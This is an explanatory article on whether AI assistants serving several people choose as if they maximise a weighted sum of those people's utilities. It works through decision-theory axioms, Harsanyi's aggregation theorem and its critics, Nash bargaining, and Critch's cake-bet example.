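# Whether trained AI systems develop coherent utility functions over outcomes affecting several principals

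## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the chooser prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe people and firms, and AI safety researchers have long argued over whether training makes AI systems choose in the same way. The question is harder when a system works for several people at once, because its choices also determine who gains and who loses.

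Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, share an AI assistant that can work four hours a day, and on most days they ask for more. On Monday it spends the last free hour on Ana's client report, and Ben's data cleaning waits until Tuesday. On Wednesday it gives the last hour to Ben, and Ana waits. After six months, their manager uses a log of several hundred such decisions to try to work out how the assistant has been choosing between Ana and Ben.

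She might find that a single utility function fits the log, which requires, for instance, that the assistant never prefers the report to the data, the data to the slide deck, and the slide deck to the report. She might also find stable weights. A weight is the number that multiplies one party's utility before the utilities are added, and it is stable if, for example, Ana counts one and a half times as much as Ben in both March and August, for both reports and slides. She can hardly tell from the log whether the function governs the assistant, so that it also predicts behaviour outside these choices, such as how much care the assistant puts into each job.

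A single utility function can fit an assistant's choices even if it gives no stable weight to each person. For example, an assistant that always helps whichever colleague is worse off maximises the smaller of two utilities, so Ana's utility counts only while it is the lower one. Harsanyi's theorem gives extra conditions under which the function must be a weighted sum. A function can also fit a system's choices but have little influence on its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that language models with coherent pairwise rankings did not reliably write better when experimenters offered them outcomes they ranked highly, although plain exhortation did change the quality of their work.

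Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the shared assistant's problem as choosing the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

within limits on who may override whom and who may see what. Each U is one user's utility and each w a weight of zero or more, which somebody sets from outside. In their tests of 26 models an executive's order beats a conflicting one from an engineer, and in scheduling a meeting everyone counts the same. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately once requests conflicted; Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. But this measures obedience to priorities that someone else has chosen. Nobody has chosen any for Ana and Ben, and the open question is what weights, if any, the assistant brings along by itself.

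Whether an assistant should add up people's preferences is a separate question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that it should not, and that the people concerned should instead negotiate standards for each role a system fills. Even if they are right, training could still produce a system that adds up preferences.

### Utility and the four axioms

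In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a chooser's preferences can be represented by numerical utilities. The chooser compares lotteries, which lead to stated outcomes with stated probabilities. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. If a finished report has utility 10 and an unfinished one has utility 0, a method that finishes the report seven times in ten has expected utility 7.

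The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, which in the assistant's case come to this:

- Completeness: of any two options, the chooser prefers one or holds the two exactly equally good. The assistant ranks Ana's report against Ben's data or treats them as tied, and "these cannot be compared" is not an answer.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the report beats the data and the data beats the slides, the report beats the slides.
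- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Some chance of finishing both requests, at the risk of finishing neither, is exactly as good as finishing Ana's for certain.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, so long as the rest of the lottery is the same. If the report beats the data, a coin toss between report and slides beats a coin toss between data and slides.

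The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the chooser does.

Philosophers have disputed each of these axioms. Whether completeness holds depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a choice, completeness holds automatically, because the chooser always ends up choosing something. If it is a judgement about which option is better, one can doubt that everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. An experiment that accepts only "A" or "B" therefore guarantees completeness by design.

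The continuity axiom rules out giving one principal strict priority over another. If the executive's request always comes before the engineer's, no gain to the engineer can make up for even the smallest added chance of failing the executive, and no finite weight on the executive can represent this preference.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many also choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The two problems differ only in that both options in the first include an additional 66% chance of $2,400. No utility function over sums of money fits both preferences. The economist Maurice Allais published an example of this kind in the early 1950s, and decision theorists still disagree about whether it counts against the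 people or the axiom.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. This assumption suits dice better than an assistant guessing how long a job will take, as one commenter argues under the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?*. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem instead uses a longer list of axioms to derive the chooser's probabilities and utilities together.

### Why weights need a common scale

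Suppose Ben's request can be done today, tomorrow or never, and he is indifferent between tomorrow for certain and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of today and a one-in-four chance of never. If never has a utility of 0 and today has a utility of 1, tomorrow must have a utility of 0.75. Utilities of 1 for never, 4 for tomorrow and 5 for today describe the same preferences. We can multiply all his utilities by any positive number and add any constant without changing the preferences they describe, much as we can convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

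Now suppose Ana feels the same way about her own request. A day's delay could still be worse for one of them than for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank the same three holidays alike and would accept the same gambles among them, even though one would be thrilled with the top destination and the other thinks it only the least bad of the three.

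This makes weights hard to interpret. If both colleagues' utilities run from 0 to 1 and are weighted equally, serving Ana today and dropping Ben's request scores 1, the same as the reverse. If Ben's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 10, which changes nothing about Ben, serving him scores 10 and serving Ana still scores 1. Restoring the tie requires cutting his weight to a tenth. The choices alone don't make the scales comparable, so "the assistant weights them equally" has no meaning without a further assumption, such as that the distance from worst outcome to best is the same for everyone or that an hour saved is worth the same to each.

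One way around the difficulty is to infer an exchange rate from an assistant's choices. The rate is how much of one party's benefit the assistant will give up for a unit of another's. If it will take up to three hours of Ben's time to save Ana two, the rate is one and a half of Ben's hours for one of hers. Measuring this rate requires counting hours but not knowing anyone's utilities. However, the rate depends on how much an hour is worth to each person as well as on the weight the assistant gives each of them. When Ana has a deadline, an hour is worth more to her, so an assistant with fixed weights will trade at a different rate than it did the week before. A changing exchange rate is therefore weak evidence against stable weights unless one also knows what the hours were worth.

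### Principals and affected parties

A principal is a party that an AI system acts for. An affected party is anyone whose welfare a choice changes, whether or not the system acts for them. Ana and Ben are principals. Ben's customers, who get their figures a day late, are affected parties but not principals.

AI companies distinguish between those a model acts for and the others it affects. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word "principals" only for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Claude should also consider other people's interests, but without acting on their behalf. When it translates for someone, the person they are speaking to is not a principal. When it negotiates for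 someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. OpenAI's account of the document that sets out its models' intended behaviour describes a chain of command of OpenAI, developers and users. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own.

An order of precedence among principals doesn't specify how much weight each one gets, and a system that applied the order without exception would violate the continuity axiom. Anthropic says its ordering is not a strict hierarchy, so weights are at least possible.

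Much of the experimental evidence concerns affected parties rather than principals. A researcher asks a language model which of two events it would prefer, and the people who would benefit have not asked the model for anything. Such a model might trade off the welfare of these strangers at a steady rate. Principals such as Ana and Ben are different because they give the model instructions, may hold different ranks, and will notice which of them keeps losing out. The same rate may well apply to them, but showing this would require a separate experiment.

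### Acting as if, and having a utility function inside

Two assistants could leave identical logs even if one computes a score for each colleague and adds up the scores, while the other follows a long list of rules that happens to give the same answers. Both act as if they maximised some utility function U, but only the first contains a representation of U and uses it to choose. The two may therefore behave differently on a request that the rules do not cover.

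The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two approaches to utility. One takes utilities as basic and lets them determine preferences. The other, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem follows, starts with preferences and derives utilities from them. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that theorems of this type cannot be used to determine what anyone's utilities are.

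*What are we assuming about utility functions?* repeats an old point from this debate, that one can model seemingly anything as if it maximised utility. One assigns utility 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. A good fit is therefore informative only if the observer describes outcomes in fairly coarse terms chosen beforehand, such as who got how many hours. If "Ana got an hour on a Monday after Ben had sent a curt message" counts as a separate outcome, some utility function will fit any log.

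A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for each candidate and picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where the temperature T sets how random the pick is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proves that this rule is exactly a random utility model, which adds random noise to fixed scores and picks the candidate with the highest total. Every model that samples text this way therefore has a utility function over tokens, however it was trained. But the same paper finds that the models' economic preferences change with how the experimenters present the options, so a score for the token "A" in one prompt does not amount to a utility for Ana's welfare.

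There is better evidence that a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, carry information about its preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted a utility to each task from those choices. They then searched the models' activations for a direction that would predict the utilities. On tasks outside the training set, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and were more accurate than predictions from a separate model's encoding of the task text.

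A direction can predict choices without causing them, so the researchers intervened. In Gemma, they added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Going from a strong push against a task to an equally strong push for it raised the chance that Gemma chose it from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The direction therefore comes close to being a representation that Gemma uses to choose. But it scores tasks Gemma might do, not anybody's welfare, and the scores change with the character Gemma is playing. Harmful tasks scored well below benign ones by default, but above them when a prompt had Gemma play an evil persona.

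### Training in outline

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations. In the next stage, preference training, people or other AI systems compare pairs of outputs. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons to give any output a single score, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Yang and colleagues point out that the example conversations normally have one user role and that the feedback is usually reduced to one number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the method assumes a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Methods vary by company. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has Claude critique and revise its own answers against written principles and does not rely on human feedback alone.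 In a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, automatic checks or graders score the attempts, and the developers' algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The result of this training is a policy, the rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does.

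## Theorems that derive fixed weights over several parties

A utility function can fit all of the assistant's choices without giving Ana and Ben fixed weights. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gives conditions under which the weights must be fixed. Harsanyi wrote about how a society or an impartial observer should rank policies, but his theorem applies to anyone who chooses for several people.

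### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem has four premises. For the shared assistant they are:

- Ana's preferences and Ben's preferences each satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The assistant's own preferences satisfy them too.
- All three agree on the probabilities in every lottery.
- If Ana and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the assistant. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

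It follows that the assistant's utility function has the form

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + c

where U₁ is Ana's utility, U₂ is Ben's and c is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Mongin (1994) states the result in this form for any number of people. The same two weights apply to every outcome and every lottery, so Ana cannot count for more when the job is a report than when it is a slide deck. But the premises don't determine what the weights are. An assistant that weights Ana and Ben equally satisfies all four, and so does one that counts Ana a hundred times as much.

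The third premise matters because people often disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) find that the theorem extends poorly to Savage's framework, where each person may have their own probabilities. The second premise is an assumption about the chooser, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a trained system to meet it.

### A proof for two people

Harsanyi's own proof uses some algebra that is hard to interpret. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than averaging. Its example divides fruit between two people, and the same steps work for Ana's and Ben's requests.

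Each request can be done today, tomorrow or never. Each colleague's utility is 1 if their own request is done today and 0 if it is never done. As before, Ben values tomorrow at 0.75. Ana now has a tight deadline and is indifferent between tomorrow and even odds of today or never, so she values tomorrow at 0.5. The assistant has its own scale, with 1 for doing both requests today and 0 for never doing either. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to doing Ana's request today and never doing Ben's, and 0.4 to the reverse. What utility x must it assign to doing both tomorrow?

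1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads means that both colleagues get their work tomorrow and tails means that neither ever does. In the second, heads means that Ana gets hers tomorrow and Ben never does, and tails means the reverse. Ana has a 50% chance of tomorrow in both, and so does Ben. Each is indifferent between the tosses, so by the fourth premise the assistant is too.
2. Now consider doing Ana's request tomorrow and Ben's never. Ana is indifferent between this and even odds of today or never for her own work, and Ben gets nothing either way. The assistant must therefore be indifferent as well, which makes its utility half of 0.6, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, doing Ben's request tomorrow and Ana's never has a utility of 0.75 times 0.4, which is also 0.3.
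3. The first coin toss has an expected utility of x/2, and the second has an expected utility of 0.3. They must be equal, so x is 0.6.

This is 0.6 times Ana's utility plus 0.4 times Ben's. The same steps give 0.6a + 0.4b for any other utilities a and b in place of 0.5 and 0.75. Each weight is the assistant's utility for fully serving that colleague and ignoring the other, and in this example Ana counts one and a half times as much as Ben.

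The result depends mainly on the first step, which means that the assistant's preferences cannot depend on whether the colleagues are served together or separately, so long as each has the same chances. An assistant that maximises the smaller of the two utilities violates this condition, so it can have a utility function without having fixed weights. Suppose it must choose between a coin toss and a lottery. In the toss, either both requests get done today or neither ever does, so the smaller utility is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, for an average of 0.5. The lottery has a 45% chance of serving only Ana today, a 45% chance of serving only Ben today and a 10% chance of serving both. Each colleague prefers the lottery, which gives them a 55% chance instead of 50%. But the smaller utility averages only 0.1 in the lottery, so the assistant picks the toss.

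*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies this point to an AI built to act for all of humanity. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that if the AI has a utility function but doesn't maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, it may choose something that everyone thinks is worse than an alternative. People who want an extra term for equality would have to accept this risk. One commenter replied that someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should ask which premise they reject.

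### Signs and uniqueness of the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. A spiteful assistant that subtracts Ben's utility from Ana's satisfies it perfectly, because whenever both colleagues are indifferent the difference doesn't change either. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* accordingly gives only a linear combination with real coefficients for this case. Stronger Pareto conditions narrow down the signs:

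| Condition | What it requires of the assistant | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | It is indifferent whenever both colleagues are | Positive, negative or zero |
| Weak Pareto | It prefers A to B whenever both colleagues do | Zero or more, and not all zero |
| Strong Pareto | It also prefers A when one colleague does and the other is indifferent | All positive |

The second row assumes that both colleagues rank at least one pair of options the same way. Given such a pair, weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference, as the post on CEV shows. Suppose both colleagues are indifferent between A and B but the assistant prefers B. If we add to A a tiny chance of something they both want, both prefer the new A to B, so the assistant must too, however tiny the chance is. By continuity, the assistant cannot have preferred B to the original A.

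A zero weight for Ben passes this test. The assistant still prefers whatever both colleagues prefer, because Ana prefers it. But it doesn't care whether Ben gets help that makes no difference to Ana, and strong Pareto rules this out.

Harsanyi's proof also assumed that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another, though he didn't state this until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Resnik with noticing the gap in 1983. Mathematicians have since proved the theorem without the assumption, but then the weights may not be unique. Suppose Ana and Ben work on the same project and gain equally from everything the assistant does. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 3 and 1, and so do weights of 3 and −1, since 3u − u is a positive multiple of u. This is why Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, say only that under strong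 Pareto all the weights *can* be chosen to be positive. If outcomes do recombine freely, the ratio of the weights is unique once somebody has fixed the scales of the two utilities. A manager who wants to learn the ratio from a log needs cases where the colleagues' interests differ.

### Weights from the shape of the attainable set

Another way to derive weights assumes much less about the assistant. Suppose one policy gives Ana an expected utility of 8 and Ben 2, while a second gives Ana 4 and Ben 6. If the assistant tosses a fair coin at the start to choose which policy to follow, Ana's expected utility is 6 and Ben's is 4. By changing the odds, it can reach any point on the line segment between the two original pairs. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so random mixing makes the set of attainable utility pairs convex.

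Now take a Pareto-optimal pair, meaning that no attainable pair is better for one colleague without being worse for the other. On a graph with Ana's utility across and Ben's upwards, the pairs that are better for both lie above it and to its right, and none of them is attainable. These better pairs also form a convex set. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap, and this line must pass through the chosen pair. Its equation is

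w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = k

for some numbers w₁, w₂ and k. Every attainable pair lies on the line or on its lower side, so none has a higher weighted sum than the chosen pair. Neither weight can be negative, because then some of the pairs that are better for both would also fall on the lower side.

So any assistant that wastes nothing acts as if it maximised some weighted sum, whether or not its preferences satisfy the axioms. But the argument covers only one pair chosen from one set. The weights come from the slope of the line, which may be different in another set.

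Sometimes a Pareto-optimal choice maximizes a weighted sum of utilities only if Ben's weight is zero. Suppose the attainable pairs fill a quarter circle, with u₁² + u₂² at most 1 and neither utility negative, and the assistant picks (1, 0), the best point for Ana. This is Pareto-optimal because any gain for Ben lowers Ana's utility. But a gain of 0.1 for Ben lowers it by only about 0.005, and a gain of 0.01 by about 0.00005. If Ben had any positive weight, however small, a small enough gain for him would raise the weighted sum, so his weight must be zero. If the assistant mixes a finite number of policies, the attainable set has straight edges, and every Pareto-optimal pair maximizes a weighted sum in which both weights are positive.

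If the assistant can't randomize between options, there may be no weights for which a Pareto-optimal option has the highest weighted sum. Suppose it has three options, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to Ana and Ben. The third is Pareto-optimal, since each of the others is worse for one of them. But if Ana's weight, w₁, is at least as large as Ben's, the first option scores 10w₁ and the third at most 8w₁. If Ben's weight is larger, the second option likewise beats the third. A coin toss between the first two would give each person an expected 5, which is better for both than 4. An assistant that picks (4, 4) when it could have tossed a coin must be taking into account something other than each person's expected value, such as whether either of them ends up with nothing.

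### The hospital administrator and the fruit trades

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), using purchases instead of lotteries. His main example comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which a hospital administrator named Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most of the subjects were angry at Robert for even considering the question.

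Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options. A transplant saves one life for $1,000,000. A dialysis machine saves three for $100,000. Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically saves an expected hundred lives for $10,000. Robert cares only about the number of lives saved. If he buys the transplant but not the dialysis machine, swapping them would save two more people and leave him with an extra $900,000. If he makes every such improvement, there must be some price per life, say $500,000, below which he takes every option and above which he rejects every option. This is true even though he doesn't value money itself, because money spent on one option can't be used to save lives through another.

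The case with two kinds of beneficiary is closer to Ana and Ben's. Robert may think that a ten-year-old's life is worth five times a seventy-year-old's. He would then move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. This saves six fewer lives, but it is consistent with his view. If he also twice gives up one child elsewhere to save two old people, he saves the same number of children overall and four fewer old people.

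Yudkowsky works through the same mistake with fruit. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange.

| Trade | Apples | Oranges | Apples per orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

She ends with three fewer apples and the same number of oranges, so she would have done better not to trade. Her strategy is dominated, meaning another available option does at least as well in every respect and better in at least one. This is true however much she likes oranges, as long as she values apples. Yudkowsky's general claim is that if no set of relative values fits all her trades, she could have rearranged them to end up with more of some fruit and no less of any other. An assistant that traded Ana's hours for Ben's at these rates would leave Ana with three fewer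 hours and Ben with the same number as before.

He adds that the options must be small compared with the budget. Robert cannot buy an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, even though it costs only $2,000 a life. If he has $4 million left, he may have to save eight lives with it because the option that saves fifteen costs $5 million. The difficulty, as with the pair (4, 4), is that nobody can buy part of an option. The price of a life may also be a range. If Robert takes everything below $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, and the list has nothing in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Nor does Robert need to have a price in mind. He might think it taboo to put a price on a life, and keep adjusting his purchases until he can't find a way to save anyone else.

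The comparison with Ana's hours also assumes that an hour is worth the same to her whenever the assistant trades it, which isn't true when she has a deadline.

### A rule that wastes nothing and has no fixed weights

An assistant can make a Pareto-optimal choice every time and still have no fixed weights. Suppose it picks the option with the largest product of Ana's and Ben's utilities. Raising either utility raises the product as long as the other is above zero, so the choice is Pareto-optimal whenever some available option gives both of them positive utility.

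On Monday, the best available pairs of utilities lie on the line u₁ + u₂ = 1, where the product u₁u₂ = u₁(1 − u₁) is largest at (½, ½). If the weights were unequal, the weighted sum would be largest at one end of the line. The assistant's choice of (½, ½) therefore implies weights of 1:1, under which all points on the line tie.

On Tuesday the assistant can do more for Ana, and the best pairs lie on u₁ + 2u₂ = 2. The product is (2 − 2u₂)u₂, which is largest when u₂ is ½ and u₁ is 1. This choice fits only weights of 1:2 for Ana and Ben. An assistant with Monday's equal weights would have picked (2, 0) on Tuesday, and one with Tuesday's weights would have picked (0, 1) on Monday. In general, when the product rule picks the pair (u₁, u₂), the implied ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's is u₂ to u₁, so the colleague who is doing worse counts for more.

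This rule is a simple form of the bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950, which maximizes the product of the sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The weights inferred from its choices can depend heavily on which options are available. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, Alice and Bob split a pile of tokens. Going by the discussion below the post, there are 100 tokens, and Alice can exchange each for a cent and Bob for $10 million. If they can only divide the tokens, the rule gives them 50 each, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. An assistant would choose this split only if it counted a dollar for Alice as much as a billion for Bob. If Bob can also pay Alice, the rule gives him all the tokens and has him pay her $500 million, which implies that their dollars count equally. The post takes this to show that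 the first description left out an option.

Applying the product rule to each day separately is wasteful over the two days combined. If each colleague's utilities for Monday and Tuesday are added, the rule gives Ana 1½ in total and Ben 1. Giving everything to Ben on Monday and everything to Ana on Tuesday would have given Ana 2 and still given Ben 1. Alice made the same mistake with the fruit, though here the rates at which Ana's utility trades against Ben's are one for one on Monday and two for one on Tuesday. An assistant that applied the product rule to the two-day totals would find the better plan, and would then act on both days as if it had fixed weights for Ana and Ben, somewhere between 1:1 and 1:2. The case for fixed weights is therefore much stronger for a chooser that plans all its choices as one policy than for one that makes each choice separately.

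The product rule violates one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, and which one depends on how the rule treats chance. If the assistant multiplies the colleagues' expected utilities, it violates independence. Serving only Ana gives utilities (1, 0) and serving only Ben gives (0, 1), so each option has a product of 0. A fair coin toss between them gives each colleague an expected utility of ½, and the product is ¼, so the assistant prefers the toss to either option. Independence requires it to be indifferent among all three, because it regards the two options as equally good. If the assistant instead multiplies the utilities in each final outcome and then averages the products, it satisfies independence but violates Pareto indifference, as does the assistant that maximises the smaller utility. The two versions behave identically when there is no risk, and the function u₁ × u₂ would fit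 a log of such choices perfectly.

### Diamond's objection: a fair chance

The preference for a coin toss need not be a mistake. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper, used it as an objection to the theorem. In its example, a government has one indivisible good and two citizens with equal claims to it. The government can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin. If it counts the citizens equally, independence requires it to be indifferent between the two policies, because exactly one person gets the good either way. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Epstein and Segal quote the judge in the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn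 lots.

Harsanyi (1974), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer. Epstein and Segal discuss two of his arguments. The first is that whoever wants to toss the coin once should want to toss it again. After the first citizen wins, the government faces the same choice between giving the good to one person and tossing a coin, so it would never hand over the good. The second is that people already get their genes and circumstances by chance. Harsanyi asked why an official's lottery should be fairer than this "great biological lottery".

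Epstein and Segal answer the first argument by letting the past count. Once both citizens have had an even chance and one has won, they no longer have equal claims. They illustrate this with two people who must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2 and two units add 3. If society multiplies expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose the first person wins the toss. Under the plan the two would have 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser produces 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a society that applied the rule afresh would break its promise. It keeps the promise if after the toss it maximises

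u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂

instead. The added terms come from what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. The winner would have had only 2 and the loser 12, and this raises the winner's weight relative to the loser's. At the planned outcome the two now count equally, whereas the bare product would have given the loser six times the winner's weight.

So a chooser can value fair chances and still carry out its plans, but only if its weights depend on which lotteries it has already run. Epstein and Segal also prove which functions satisfy their weaker axioms, which keep strong Pareto and continuity but replace independence with two conditions. First, if the chooser is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a lottery that gives the first a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance, and a lottery with those chances swapped. Second, when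 the people disagree about two such options, the chooser must strictly prefer an even toss between them to either one. Every function that satisfies these axioms is quadratic in the individual utilities, and the product rule is one of the simplest.

They answer the argument about nature in a similar way. Their axioms call for a coin toss only between options that are equally good for society. If nature's lottery has already given everyone a chance, then reshuffling people's genes by lottery may achieve nothing, or even make things worse. They agree with Harsanyi on this example, but their reason is that the earlier lottery has already taken place, whereas he rejects the value of lotteries altogether.

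One can also keep independence by treating "Ben lost a fair toss" and "the assistant passed Ben over" as different outcomes. But when outcomes are described this finely, the axiom rules out very little, as with the curt message in the log.

The dispute came up again in the discussion of the post on CEV. One commenter imagined two agents, one that wants 90% of the universe made into paperclips and another that wants 90% made into staples. Without an AI they would fight, each with a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off in expectation could toss a coin to decide between them, but couldn't pick a winner outright. Another participant suggested that the agents toss the coin first and then build an AI that maximises a single utility function, with fixed weights determined by the toss. The commenter agreed that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the resulting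 AI wouldn't embody the agents' joint preference for fairness.

### The Sen–Weymark objection: what the sum adds up

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Sen thought the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. The objection, as Hilary Greaves states it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, is that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function ranks outcomes in the same order as a person's well-being does, but nothing shows that equal differences in utility are equal differences in well-being.

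Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use square roots to show the difference this makes. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, so they are cautious about gambling with it. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, the total is 10, the same as if one had 10 and the other had none, so utilitarianism treats the two cases as tied. But the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, so a chooser that gives both people a weight of 1 prefers the equal split. Harsanyi's premises hold throughout, so getting from his theorem to utilitarianism requires the further premise that a person should be willing to gamble their well-being on double or nothing at even odds. The philosopher John Broome finds this premise implausible at first sight.

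Harsanyi replied to Sen in 1977 that the distinction was an elaborate "camouflage operation". He saw no gain in refusing to call these utilities measures of welfare if the correct policy maximises their sum. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but she defends him anyway. In her view, words such as "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, just as calling one box "twice the size" of another may refer to its height, the area of a face or its volume. She considers Harsanyi's scale a legitimate way to make the word precise, so she thinks Sen's complaint is about terminology. She acknowledges that most of the literature sides with Sen and Weymark. Mongin, who proved the theorem again in the formalism of social welfare functionals, concludes that at least one of Sen's major objections has an answer but that several questions of interpretation remain.

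The manager can look for fixed weights without settling what well-being is. But she can also be misled when exchange rates between colleagues shift while the weights stay fixed, which can happen even when nobody has a deadline. Suppose each colleague's utility is the square root of the hours of help received, and the assistant weights their utilities equally. When Ana has had nine hours and Ben four, a little more help adds one and a half times as much utility for Ben as for Ana. If Ben has had nine hours and Ana four, the ratio is reversed.

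Greaves does concede a related criticism, that Harsanyi's premises lead at most to a *weighted* sum of well-being, even if one accepts his way of measuring it, because each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary unit. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, another forum post, quotes Harsanyi as claiming that equal weights need no further ethical postulate. His argument for equal weights relied on an observer with the same chance of being anyone in society. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. An AI system that had learned in training to favour executives would violate this principle, but it could satisfy every premise of the 1955 theorem while counting an executive's well-being a hundred times as much as an engineer's.

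## Theorems on which the weights must change

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that Ana, Ben and the assistant all agree on the probabilities, but colleagues often disagree. Ana may think that most clients reply on time, while Ben thinks that half of them are late. If each knows what the other believes and neither can persuade the other, the best policy for the two of them may give more weight to whoever turns out to be right. The weights may also have to change if one of them is more patient than the other, even if they agree on every fact.

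### The cake bet

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved the result about beliefs, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presented it again with the same example. In the example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake equally between them or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other believes.

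Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice, who is 90% sure of red, expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also expects 27, because he is 90% sure of green. If the robot always cut the cake in half, each would get 20. Both therefore prefer the first policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights will never settle this bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. When the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, halving it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The colour makes no difference to these scores, so the outcome depends on r:

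- If r is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0.
- If r is exactly 1/3, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half, so she expects at most 20.
- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake and each expects 20.
- If r is 2/3 or more, the same argument applies with the names swapped, and Bob expects at most 20.

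For every r, at least one of them expects no more than 20.

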